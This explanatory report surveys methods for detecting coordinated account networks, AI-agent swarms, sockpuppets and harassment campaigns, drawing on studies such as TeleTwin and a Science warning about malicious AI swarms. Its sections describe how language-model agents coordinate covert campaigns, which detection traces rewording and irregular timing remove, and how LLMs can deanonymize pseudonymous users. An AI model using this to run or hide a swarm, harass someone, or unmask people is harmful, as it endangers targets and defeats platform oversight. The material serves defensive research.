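Regular posting is a poor reason to remove an account because legitimate accounts also use scheduling tools. A bakery that queues a post for nine every morning has a coefficient of variation near zero in the gaps between its posts, and so does a charity whose website automatically announces each new article on the hour. Covert operations have used the same tools. In one archive of a Chinese operation that Tian and Rizoiu examined, IFTTT, an automation service open to anyone, had posted about 824,000 of 1.9 million tweets.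 But the GRU's accounts sent 87% of their tweets through Twitter's ordinary website or web app, so a ban on automated posting would have missed most of them.

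## Can coordination be found when no two posts are alike?

Investigators can still find accounts that work together when every post is different, if the accounts keep acting on the same unusual items or making the same claim. A language model can give each account its own wording, but that doesn't change what the accounts repost, whom they follow or when they act. But nearly all of the evidence for this comes from propaganda campaigns, and a harassment campaign may leave fewer of these traces.

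### How to build a coordination network

A coordination network is a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than chance would explain. The linked accounts need not follow or mention one another, which is useful because an operator may deliberately keep them apart. The network studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed go through roughly these steps, although many skip the weighting:

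1. Choose a set of accounts and list the items each one acted on, such as posts, links or other accounts.
2. Give rare items more weight, because two accounts are less likely to share them by chance.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest links.
5. Extract clusters, which are groups of accounts with many strong links among them.

Suppose that account A acted on posts 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B on posts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C on posts 4 and 9. A common measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that acted on exactly the same items:

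similarity = shared items / √(first account's items × second account's items)

A and B share three posts, so their similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. A and C share only post 4, so theirs is 1 / √(4 × 2) = 0.35. B and C share no posts and score 0. An investigator who kept only links above 0.5 would find one cluster, containing A and B.

Weighting can overturn this result. The usual weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that acted on the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a post that 10 of them acted on weighs 4.6, and a post that 500 acted on weighs 0.7. The table shows the example recalculated with popular posts that drew 500 accounts and rare ones that drew 10.

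| Pair | No weights | Post 4 popular, the others rare | Posts 1, 2 and 3 popular, the others rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column poses a problem for anyone investigating a pile-on. If posts 1, 2 and 3 belong to the target and hundreds of people replied to them, the weighting makes those replies weak evidence that A and B are connected. This is correct, because hundreds of strangers replied to the same posts. But the more people join an attack, the less the shared target helps to identify the organised accounts among them, so the investigator has to look for something rarer that those accounts have in common.

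The choice of accounts also affects the result. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so many studies compare only the most active accounts, and some use as little as 1% of their data. That would leave out disposable accounts. An investigator who starts from the 1,000 accounts that replied to one target has fewer than 500,000 pairs to compare and can include every account.

Many studies count two actions as shared only if they happened within a set time of each other, which ranges from one second to 11 days across studies. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers usually set the cut-off for a strong link arbitrarily as well, and that a cut-off from one data set does not suit another. They also point out that the field has no agreed null model of how alike independent accounts would look. Without one, investigators rely partly on their own judgement to decide whether accounts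 are more alike than chance would explain.

### Which traces tailored text removes

Most studies build their network from a single kind of action, most often reposting the same thing. The choice of action matters much more when a language model writes the posts.

| Trace | Two accounts look connected when they | Does rewording every post remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Post the same words | Yes |
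| Similar wording | Use many of the same words and phrases | Partly |
| Similar meaning | Make the same claim, even in different languages | No, if the claim stays the same |
| Shared links or hashtags | Post the same link or hashtag | No, but many posts contain neither |
| Reposts and likes | Repost or like the same posts | No |
| Near-simultaneous action | Repeatedly act within seconds or minutes of each other | No |
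| Follows and complaints | Follow or report the same accounts | No |

An investigator can also require accounts to share a combination, such as the same link and the same hashtag. Unrelated accounts are less likely to share both, so a match is stronger evidence, but the stricter rule misses groups that coordinate more loosely. A network can also combine several kinds of action. Mannocci and colleagues found too few studies of this kind to tell whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

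A harassment campaign may leave only some of these traces. Operators promoting a website have to link to it, and operators who want a message to spread have some reason to repost it, but someone sending insults doesn't need to do either. An outside researcher looking at public replies can therefore often compare only their timing and meaning.

### Campaigns hidden in real Telegram data

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts in real data belong to a campaign, so they can't be sure how often a detector is right. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) got around this by adding invented campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts between March and August 2025, and inserted the campaigns as fake channels in their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

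In a typical campaign, ten fake channels each published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus four posts that pushed a fictional story. A language model wrote the text. The researchers varied the wording, the timing, the number of channels and several other features to make 20 kinds of campaign, and generated each kind three times.

They tried five detectors. One looked for identical text posted within an hour, and another looked for links shared within an hour. A third, the synchrony detector, looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict. A fourth compared wording, and the fifth compared meaning, using a model that turns each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, whether they are in English or Russian.

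The researchers divided the number of matches between two channels by the square root of the product of their post counts, much as in the example with accounts A, B and C. Without that correction, big news channels outranked the campaign because they all covered the same events.

The table gives each detector's AUC for ranking campaign channels above real ones, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

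| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded and spread out, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
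| Half in Russian and half in English, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Vague claims, reworded, one a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claims in each channel's own voice, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The detectors for identical text, shared links and synchronized activity each worked only on campaigns that left that trace. Comparing the meaning of posts worked perfectly or almost perfectly on every campaign that posted its story four times a day.

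The two quiet campaigns in the last rows were much harder to find than their AUCs suggest. On average, at most one of the ten channels that the meaning detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The detector had less to match in the quiet campaigns, where the campaign's story made up 1 of every 11 posts, compared with 4 of every 14 in the louder ones. Vague claims alone don't explain the result, since vague campaigns with four posts a day still scored 1.00.

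To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the meaning detector also had to flag about 32 of the 195 real channels (16.6%), so four in every five flags were wrong. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The wording detector had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the June 2025 war. Eight channels is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that a platform would have to correct each detector's bias separately.

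The perfect scores may somewhat overstate how well detection would work on real operations. The fake channels' ordinary posts all responded to the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets, so the channels may have resembled one another more than a real operator's would. They also had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulation where language-model agents imitated 100 of the real channels, and every detector failed. The meaning detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, and catching 80% of the campaign meant flagging more than half of the innocent channels. By their measure, the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar in meaning as the real ones even without a campaign, so a campaign could hardly stand out. The fake channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a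 day in the simulation instead of ten, which probably explains some of the failure.

This result is a reason to distrust detector scores from simulated networks. It may also be an early sign of a problem on real ones. If more people write their posts with the same few models, innocent accounts will look more alike, and comparing the meaning of posts will become less useful.

### Ten agents with a common goal

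The TeleTwin campaigns followed a schedule that people had set. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would coordinate without being given a schedule. Their simulation had 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten played operators promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

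The researchers tried three levels of coordination. The operators knew only the goal at the lowest level, and also knew who their teammates were at the next. At the highest level, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a common plan. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Common plan | Ordinary agents |
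|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in meaning between agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The operators left clear traces of coordination even when they knew only the goal. Their posts were much more alike than the ordinary agents' posts, and their reposts overlapped more than twice as much. Telling them who their teammates were had almost as much effect as letting them plan together.

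Orlando and colleagues call this coordination emergent and say that the agents received no explicit guidelines for it, but in their appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as including "explicit instructions for coordination". The goal-only version is better evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to. Even in that version, only the operators knew the hashtag at the start, which may have made it easy for them to recognise one another's posts.

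The study measured these traces but did not run a detector on them, so we don't know how many innocent accounts a detector would have flagged. The ordinary agents used for comparison also came from two opposing camps, whereas the operators all supported one candidate, so some of the difference in meaning could reflect political agreement rather than coordination. A harder test would compare the operators with sincere supporters of the same candidate.

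Some of the similarity arose because the agents were trying to reach an audience. In the planning sessions, several agents urged the team to adopt "a unified message framework and shared key phrases", which would help a slogan spread but also make the accounts easier to link to each other. Agents told to upset one person would have little reason to agree on a slogan.

### Will adaptive swarms escape detection?

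In January 2026, the journal Science published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a warning from 22 researchers. They argue that detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and that swarms can avoid detection by varying their slang, profile pictures and posting rhythm. They also describe a swarm that adapts its abuse to the target's responses while passing for a spontaneous crowd. They write that the target may have left public life before anyone can tell that the critics are artificial.

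The researchers want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for improbable coordination, with public audits. They expect attackers to respond by imitating real grassroots movements, and they don't expect any detector to be foolproof. Their aim is to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered.

Some of them think that a swarm's accounts will still be detectable as a group. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a press release about the paper, describes varied content that "still moves in lockstep". Filippo Menczer, a co-author who earlier helped find the fox8 botnet, takes a similar view in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026). His laboratory looks for patterns that depart from normal human interaction, on the theory that agents that look different may still reveal a common objective.

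The experiments support parts of both views. TeleTwin supports the warning about older signals, because rewording defeated the search for identical text and irregular timing defeated the search for synchrony. A campaign need not be in "lockstep" in the sense of acting at the same moment. But if the word means pursuing the same objective, TeleTwin and the Southern California simulation both found that a common message leaves a strong trace, at least while the accounts repeat it often. Once the accounts in TeleTwin slowed down, the trace was too weak to identify them reliably.

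Neither experiment tested a detector against a swarm that was trying to avoid it. TeleTwin's campaigns did not react to anything, and the Southern California agents adapted to spread their hashtag. The closest result concerns older detectors that judge one account at a time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe BotSim, a simulated botnet that runs on language models. Its creators found that detectors trained on traditional data sets lost accuracy against it. That supports the warning about mimicry but doesn't show whether a method that compares accounts would also have lost accuracy.

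It is also unclear how soon platforms will face such swarms. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a press release from a co-author's university, calls full-scale swarms theoretical. Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* reasonably points out that nobody knows how many are already in use, because they would be hard to detect. Meta says its behavioural detection still works, but the company has device and registration data that outside researchers lack.

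Schroeder, the paper's lead author, told Live Science that more sophisticated bots could have the same influence in smaller numbers. Small groups are harder to find by some methods. In TeleTwin, the wording detector's AUC fell from 0.95 for a campaign of 20 channels to 0.63 for one of five. The meaning detector still found all five channels, but each was posting the same story four times a day.

### Fans, activists and angry crowds

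People who have never been in contact often act alike because they care about the same thing. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of fans rallying behind a celebrity without agreeing on a plan. News has the same effect. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, the Telegram channels in the TeleTwin data set posted about ten times as many messages on the conflict as on a median day that summer. Channels also forwarded some messages quickly, with one forward in ten across the whole data set going out within about two minutes of the original.

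Some methods will find coordination whether or not anybody organised it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a data set of tweets about the 2019 British general election. Earlier researchers had labelled accounts in it as coordinated if their similarity scores were in the top 1%. Every data set has a top 1%, so this rule would label some accounts as coordinated even if no campaign existed. Di Marco and colleagues call the behaviour "coordinated" but not "inauthentic", because the data can't show whether the accounts were genuine.

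One way to reduce such errors is to look for accounts that are alike in two unrelated ways. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, combine what accounts talk about with warning signs such as a recent creation date, hyperactivity or unusual posting software. They accept that many innocent accounts share opinions or any given warning sign, so they look for groups in which the same opinions and the same warning signs occur together unusually often.

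They tested it on five known operations from three countries, each of which made up much less than 1% of the accounts discussing its topic on Twitter. Their score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high only if a detector finds many of the accounts in an operation without flagging many others. Combining the two kinds of evidence produced scores 1.3 to 4.8 times as high as either kind alone.

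The method would need changes before it could analyse a pile-on. It assumes that the largest group of accounts is innocent and typical. That is sensible for a national debate but may be false among the replies to one person, where attackers can be the majority. Warning signs such as language errors would also count against people who write in a second language.

A campaign can also recruit real people, whose posts then resemble its own. In TeleTwin's simulation, some innocent channels that saw the campaign's story began repeating it in their own words. In runs where the campaign had followers, these channels made up about one in seven of the innocent channels that the meaning detector flagged. In a brigade, they would be the followers who read an accusation, believe it and join in. They may have broken the platform's rules, but no operator controls them, and a platform that removed them as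 part of a network of fake accounts would be misclassifying them.

### How researchers check a cluster

Most researchers check a cluster after finding it by looking at whether its accounts score highly on a bot detector, use toxic language or have since been suspended. These checks are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they are weak proof of coordination. A bot detector may miss deceptive accounts that people run by hand. Suspensions show only what the platform caught, possibly with similar methods, so they can't confirm that a detector has correctly found accounts the platform missed.

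Other studies use lists of accounts that a platform has removed and publicly linked to an operation. These lists are more informative if the researchers also include suitable innocent accounts. Di Marco and colleagues used a collection of takedowns that includes control accounts, which posted the same hashtags at about the same time as the operation. A detector that only recognised interest in the topic would flag both groups and do badly. For harassment, the equivalent controls would be sincere critics who replied to the same target during the same hours.

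A detector's precision also depends on the proportion of operation accounts in the test data. After Di Marco and colleagues filtered their networks, 140 of the 275 accounts in the Spanish network were operation accounts, compared with 7 of 10,141 in one of the Russian networks. The detector from the earlier base-rate example, which catches 95% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 2% of other accounts, would have a precision of about 98% on the Spanish network and 3% on the Russian one.

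### From propaganda to harassment

The basic method should carry over to harassment, since an investigator can compare accounts by whom they attack as easily as by what they repost. The scores probably won't carry over, because the operations behind the results above were all trying to spread a message. Mannocci and colleagues mention harassment mostly in passing in their survey.

The biggest difference may be in what the posts mean. TeleTwin's best detector succeeded because every account in a campaign told the same story. Agents harassing one person could also share a story, for instance by all accusing the target of fraud. But one could instead mock the target's appearance while another questioned their qualifications and a third pretended to be a disappointed friend. These replies would share a purpose and perhaps a tone, but not the claims that the detector matches. No study described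 here has tested the detector on this kind of abuse.

An operator who attacks many people is easier to find than one who attacks a single victim. Suppose a platform has 10 million active accounts, and 1,000 of them send hostile replies to one journalist and 1,000 to another. If the two groups were independent, the expected overlap would be 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.1 accounts. Finding 40 accounts in both groups would be a strong reason to look closer. That overlap would be less surprising if both journalists covered the same football club, because the same angry fans might have attacked both.

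This kind of evidence suits a state programme that works through a list of critics. The account that insulted Li Ying in January 2025 and Sanae Takaichi that November is a small example. A private grudge usually has one victim, so there may be no second target to compare the attackers across. The investigator then has to rely on the replies to that one person.

Mass reporting leaves no public posts to compare, but a platform can build the same network from its complaint records. Two accounts that reported the same five obscure dissidents are worth investigating, even if they worded their complaints very differently. Reporting the same celebrity is only weak evidence of a link, because many unrelated users do it. A group of volunteers who report racist accounts would form a similar cluster, so the platform also has to check whether the complaints were false.

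## Can one operator's sockpuppets be linked?

Investigators can sometimes show that one operator runs a group of accounts, most convincingly when a platform's technical records match the accounts' public behavior. Writing style also helps, but much less if a language model rather than a person wrote the posts, because any habits the accounts share may come from the model, and many unrelated people use the same model.

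Evidence that accounts are coordinated doesn't prove that they share an operator, since separate people can also act alike. Researchers sometimes blur this difference. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), a study of 174,458 AI agents on one platform, classed 66.1% of them as "puppets" because they met at least one of four tests. The test that caught the most agents (98,504) was for three or more posts less than a second apart. That pattern shows automation, but an agent can produce it on its own. Only 27 agents met the test for posting in synchrony with others.

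Once a platform proves that accounts are linked, it can act against all of them. Wikipedia, for example, can block every related account and ban the person behind them. Moderators can also remove a banned user's new account before it breaks any other rule, but only if they can link it to the old one. Links matter in court too. In 2014 a Florida court granted a temporary injunction in a case about hostile reviews of a business posted under several false names. One of the defendants had admitted to using four names, which is stronger evidence of a link than any detector can provide.

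### *An Army of Me*

In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) laid the foundation for later work by separating the question of whether an account is a sockpuppet from the question of whether two accounts belong to the same person. Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, gave them complete records from nine communities, including CNN, Breitbart and NPR. The records covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, with an anonymised IP address for each post.

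Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets, so the researchers had to infer which accounts were sockpuppets. They treated two accounts as a pair if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. Because a whole office can share one address, they first dropped the 5% most used addresses and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses. This left 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, mostly pairs. The definition covers anyone with two accounts, including people who didn't hide it.

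They then trained classifiers on three kinds of evidence:

- activity, such as the time between posts, the share of posts that were replies, and how many discussions two accounts had in common
- the community's reaction, such as downvotes, reports and deletions
- wording, such as sentence length, swearing and the use of "I"

The researchers matched each sockpuppet with an ordinary user who had posted about as much in the same discussions. The classifier distinguished sockpuppets from these users with an AUC of only 0.68. Given one sockpuppet, it distinguished another run by the same operator from an ordinary account with an AUC of 0.91, or 0.86 using activity alone. An operator's sockpuppets are therefore much easier to detect once a defender has identified one of them.

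The AUC of 0.91 is probably too high for most real cases. The researchers selected pairs that had posted in the same discussions, and the classifier used shared discussions as evidence, so the score partly reflects how the pairs were chosen. The data also left out operators whose accounts never shared an address. Even with an AUC of 0.91, about 9% of ordinary accounts would score higher than the true partner, so if 1,000 accounts had replied to a target, around 90 unrelated ones would rank above it.

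### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Forensic linguists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if two accounts share an operator than if they don't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a banned user has returned as one of 1,000 accounts. The odds that any particular account is theirs start at 1 to 999. If an account's writing style matches the banned user's, and such a match is 100 times more likely when the same person wrote both, the odds become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A device match with a likelihood ratio of 50 would then raise the probability to 83%. An investigator can multiply the ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Posting hours and home region, for example, are not independent, because people in one region tend to be awake at the same time.

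Stylometry identifies an author by measurable writing habits, such as punctuation and the use of small words like "of" and "but". Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years, which left a lot of text to analyze. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists could tell that he used them for different grammatical purposes. On five standard sets of same-author tests, the style model in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) had an AUC of 0.74, the second-best score of the methods compared.

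Shared interests are useful for finding accounts to examine. In *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), the think tank ISD sorted 1,988 editors of 49 pages about Ukraine into 176 clusters by the meaning of their edits. But editors in the same cluster may only share the same politics. Being active at the same hours is even weaker evidence of a single operator, since millions of people keep the same hours.

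Accounts run by one operator often support each other. In the Disqus data, paired sockpuppets voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 times for random pairs of ordinary users. Open support in arguments was less common. Kumar and colleagues found that 30% of sockpuppets backed their partner's arguments, 60% were neutral and 10% argued against their partner, sometimes so weakly that they may have been trying to discredit the side they were pretending to take. A search for accounts that praise each other would therefore miss most sockpuppets, and accounts that harass someone may have no reason to talk to each other.

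Technical records are usually the strongest evidence that two accounts share an operator. If the accounts have the same recovery email address or phone number, whoever controls it can probably get into both. Operators may also be less careful with details that the public can't see. On Disqus, the email addresses of paired sockpuppets were 50% more alike than those of ordinary accounts, while their display names were only 25% more alike.

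Records can also link the wrong people. Families and offices share internet connections, and accounts from one vendor may carry traces of the same devices even though different customers run them. A match between registration records may therefore identify the vendor rather than the operator, as may have happened with Meta's 575,000 dormant accounts.

### How Wikipedia investigates

Wikipedia's volunteers have combined these kinds of evidence for years. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, anyone who accuses two accounts of having one operator must cite specific edits that suggest it. A clerk or administrator then compares the accounts' behavior. If that evidence is clear, a checkuser, one of a small group of editors with special access, may also look at technical data. Meta-Wiki's manual *CheckUser* lists this data as IP addresses and the details a browser sends about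 itself.

Wikipedia's tool for checking accounts' technical records can show that two accounts used the same IP address and device, but this doesn't prove that one person used both. Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets calls behavioural analysis the most important tool. Requiring behavioural evidence before checking technical records also prevents a harasser from having a target's records opened simply by filing a complaint.

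The best-known case is Operation Orangemoody, named after the first account investigators uncovered. A ring of paid editors found businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected and charged them to publish and protect the articles. After a two-month investigation in 2015, administrators blocked 381 accounts. *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015) quotes a news report that editors also deleted 210 articles the accounts had created.

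According to ThinkProgress' *Wikipedia editors uncover extortion scam and extensive cybercrime syndicate*, the investigators could see when and where a user had logged on and what the user had edited, but they were not allowed to trawl through the records, so they needed a starting point. They started with accounts that edited the same group of articles under different names and in similar language.

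The evidence pointed to a group rather than one person. ThinkProgress quotes a description of the accounts as "all from the same organization" or "in cahoots with each other". Wikipedia didn't have to determine which was true, because its rules also forbid recruiting friends to support one side of a dispute. A social platform with a similar rule could act against a coordinated group without proving who controlled each account.

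Software can do part of this work, but not reliably enough to replace the volunteers. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 past investigations. They gave a model the edits of one account from a sockpuppet group, including the short notes in which editors explain their changes. The model then had to distinguish edits by the group's other accounts from edits that innocent people made to the same articles in the same period.

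The best version, which was trained to adapt to one investigation after another, had an AUC of 0.79. A version trained on how sockpuppets write in general scored 0.63, worse than one with no training on earlier cases (0.68). Like the Disqus results, this suggests that a known account is a better guide than a general picture of sockpuppets. About 69% of the edits that the best version flagged came from sockpuppets. Sockpuppets made about a third of the test edits, so precision would be lower where they were rarer. The best version did worst when an operator left the notes blank or used conventional phrases, and short insults would probably be just as difficult.

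Larger data sets don't necessarily help with linking. *FISSION* (2026) uses a Wikipedia data set with 132,890 labelled sockpuppets among 3.3 million accounts, where the median account had made a single edit. The data don't record which sockpuppets had the same operator, so researchers can use them to test methods for detecting sockpuppets but not for linking them.

### When a model writes every persona

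An operator who lets a model write everything leaves none of their own style in the posts. If the operator drafts each post and a model rewords it, some of that style may survive. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models instructed to hide an author's identity by paraphrasing, and found that this worked much better for some users than for others.

Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could write as a particular person. They gave it samples of a target's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text in the target's style, using four kinds of prompt. They then compared the results with the target's real writing using six verification methods. The imitations generally failed to pass as the target's writing. Some methods rejected them more accurately than ordinary texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was more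 varied.

This helps people whom attackers try to frame with invented posts, provided there is enough text. The tests on tweets used 500 tokens of disputed writing, about 20 short replies. The attack was also basic, and a model trained further on the target's writing might do better. But the study offers little help in finding the attacker, because Zeng and Nini compared each imitation with the person it imitated and did not test whether any trace of the original writer remained.

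Accounts that use the same model may still share stylistic traces. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) argues that these traces remain even after someone has altered the text to fool a detector. They could at best identify the model. If 10% of the accounts on a platform use one model, two accounts that an operator runs with it would both show its traces, while an unrelated account would have a 10% chance of showing them. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 10, which would raise the probability of a match from 0.1% to 1% in the example with 1,000 accounts.

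A shared prompt or memory would be much more revealing, because far fewer accounts have it in common. Ten personas working from one brief might all give the same wrong date for an event in the target's life. Personas that share a memory, as the invented identities in the AISI incident presumably did, might mention something the target had told only one of them. A private detail is better evidence than a public claim, which any reader can repeat. Even then, the accounts could belong to several people who share information. None of the studies described here measured how often agents make such mistakes.

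### Matching accounts by what people reveal

Language models can also link accounts by the facts their owners mention, such as a job, a city or a hobby. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model summarises what each account reveals and software finds the most similar profiles. A model then picks a match from this shortlist or declines to pick one. The system ranks the matches by confidence so the user can decide how many errors to accept.

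In a separate test, an AI agent received a summary of each person's posts and searched the web for their real name. The first row of the table shows the result of that test, and the other rows show results from the matching system. Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers.

| Task | Candidates | Share correctly matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
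| Find a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in one film forum to their posts in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method that matched accounts without language models found 0.1% of the LinkedIn members' accounts. The web search cost $1 to $4 per person.

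These figures probably overstate how many people the system would find in practice. The researchers used Hacker News members who had publicly linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they would know the right answers, and then removed the links. People who want to stay anonymous presumably reveal less. Every search in the table also had a correct match. The researchers estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system would still find about 9% of those matches, at 90% precision.

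They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, although the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the names were right.

The system would probably do much worse on an operator's sockpuppets. Its clues come from people's real lives, and an invented job and home town reveal nothing about the person who invented them. In the film test, where the only clues were opinions about films, the system at 90% precision matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An account used only to insult one person for a week may never reveal that much. Lermen and colleagues did not test accounts whose histories a model had made up.

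### The danger to targets

A dissident who has posted honestly under a pseudonym for years gives such a system far more evidence than an attacker's throwaway account does. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use it to identify dissidents and journalists, and that abuse survivors and whistleblowers are also at risk. Someone who knows a target's real name can also harass them offline, as the Chinese "cyber special operations" unit reportedly did.

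The researchers doubt that AI companies can prevent this, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They suggest that platforms limit bulk access to users' posts. That would protect pseudonymous users, but it would also take data away from outside researchers who look for coordinated accounts.

Defenders can also expose people by mistake. Raszewski and De Kock warn that their model might reveal harmless second accounts, which some Wikipedia editors keep for safety when writing about contentious politics. Other users can endanger editors. Global Voices reports that members of a mainland Chinese Wikipedia chat group had discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security authorities. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned seven users after an investigation.

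Courts can also demand whatever records a platform keeps. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's editor-written newspaper, reported that a court had ordered the Wikimedia Foundation to hand over the IP and email addresses of eight editors. Such disclosures seem to be rare. In *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*, HaeB and Bri (2025) report that requests for user data in the first half of 2025 could have affected 64 accounts but affected one.

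Deleting records early reduces this risk, but it also destroys evidence. Since November 2025, people who edit the English Wikipedia without logging in have received temporary accounts in place of a visible IP address. People with access to these addresses may use them only to deal with abuse such as vandalism and harassment (Sifaoui, 2025, *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*). Wikipedia stores each address for 90 days, according to its page on temporary accounts. On 11 December 2025, one sockpuppet case from 30 August was still waiting for a clerk after 103 days.

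## Can an attack be recognised from the target's side?

A platform can often tell that a person is under attack by comparing the replies, messages and complaints they receive now with what they normally receive. It can do this without deciding whether any sender is a machine or which senders share an operator. But an unusual surge in hostility does not show that anybody organised it, so this evidence is much better for protecting the target than for punishing the senders.

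Detection from the target's side also works against disposable accounts. An account that sends one short insult and disappears produces too little text for a text detector and too few actions for a timing test, but it still adds one to the target's count.

### Thirty replies in an hour

Suppose that a user normally gets 4 replies an hour from strangers and suddenly gets 30. The simplest model of such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that replies arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* replies in an hour is

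P(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

In a Poisson model with an average of 4 replies an hour, the chance that a user gets 30 or more in a given hour is about 1 in 10¹⁶, which is about once in a trillion years.

Real users get hours with 30 or more replies far more often than the Poisson formula predicts, because replies don't arrive at a constant rate or independently of each other. The rate depends on the time of day and on what the user has just posted. Replies also prompt other replies, and a single share by a popular account can bring hundreds of strangers. A more realistic model lets the rate vary from hour to hour. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 replies per hour, the chance of at least *k* replies in an hour is (4/5)^*k*. For 30 replies that is about 1 in 800, or roughly once a month. A platform should therefore base its alarm threshold on the user's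 own past bursts rather than on the Poisson formula.

Even one false alarm per user per month is too many if the response is drastic. At that rate, a platform that checked a million users every hour would get about 30,000 false alarms a day.

Bursts are just as common in real data. *TUBERAIDER* (Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for tracing hate raids on YouTube videos. It flags a possible raid on any day when a video gets more comments than its daily average plus one standard deviation. Of 20,325 videos, 19,763 had at least one such peak, and those had 17.5 on average. All of the videos had been linked from communities known for hostility, but raiders are unlikely to have attacked 97% of them, let alone that often.

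Counting replies can miss an attack. Ten accounts that each send ten replies a day add only about four an hour. For a user who normally gets about four an hour, that doubles the rate without producing a sharp spike. If the abuse goes on for months, it becomes part of the user's normal rate, so the platform also needs to compare the user with similar people or with an earlier, quieter period.

### Who is replying?

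The senders' accounts and messages can help to separate an attack from a popular post.

| Evidence | Why it helps | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the senders' accounts | Operators have to replace accounts that the platform removes | Many people have just joined the platform |
| Prior contact with the target | Most attackers have none, and a few may return every day | A popular post also reaches strangers |
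| Hostility | It separates abuse from congratulations | The target has done something that angers people |
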